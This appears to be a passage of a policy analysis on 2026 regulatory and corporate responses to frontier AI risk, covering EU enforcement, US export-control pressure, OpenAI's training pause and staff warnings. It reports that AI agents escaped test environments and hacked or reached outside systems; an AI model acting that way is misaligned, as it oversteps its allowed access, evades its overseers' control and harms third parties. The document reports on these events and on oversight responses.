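On the day that most of the high-risk duties would have begun, the Commission gained new powers over companies that make general-purpose models. It can now evaluate the models, restrict their sale, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). Legislators had set that date in 2024 without any incident prompting them, but the Commission started using its powers in response to incidents. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their agents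 had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. On 4 December, Reuters, relaying a Bloomberg report, wrote that the Commission planned to formally investigate both companies. Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts such testing as research.

In the United States the pressure came from the executive branch. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system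 in practice. Because the government restrained both companies, neither could simply take advantage of the other's delay. Outsiders can't easily judge what would trigger another intervention, because by early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

OpenAI tightened its own controls after an incident and a test result. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, disclosed that the company could not rule out critical hacking abilities in its unreleased model Astra. Within two weeks OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also tightening its sandboxes and network access because an unreleased model had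 reached external systems during internal tests. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 percent.

The breach probably made the pause easier to justify, but the written framework also contributed. Since April 2025 it had required safeguards during development, not only at release, for any model rated Critical. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gave a model that rating for the first time. The company may have cut its capacity to check models shortly before. The Financial Times reported that it had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

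OpenAI then asked for rules that would bind its rivals too. On 28 September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By 1 December, the company was proposing that all developers prove their safeguards at agreed thresholds, beginning with how well people can monitor a model. It said its own pause had hurt it competitively, as *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports. The proposal is close to the recommendation based on the race model, but it leaves the exact threshold open.

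Customers do not appear to have driven any of these changes. The agents broke into systems that belonged to outsiders, who could complain to a regulator but had no contract to cancel.

Employees were much more vocal. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #81*, 2026). David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left soon afterwards. On 24 November, Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Neither company committed to anything in its response.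 OpenAI had begun its new requirements after the events of August, so little of that change can be attributed to staff pressure.

Employees could still be the people best placed to warn of dangers from models that nobody outside the company has seen. Anthropic's policy lets them report violations anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation. In July, however, Anthropic stopped promising unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance, and now promises them to at least 200 employees. It cited the company's growth and the sensitivity of some details. Other cleared staff receive a lightly redacted version, which may omit facts that matter to the assessment of risk.
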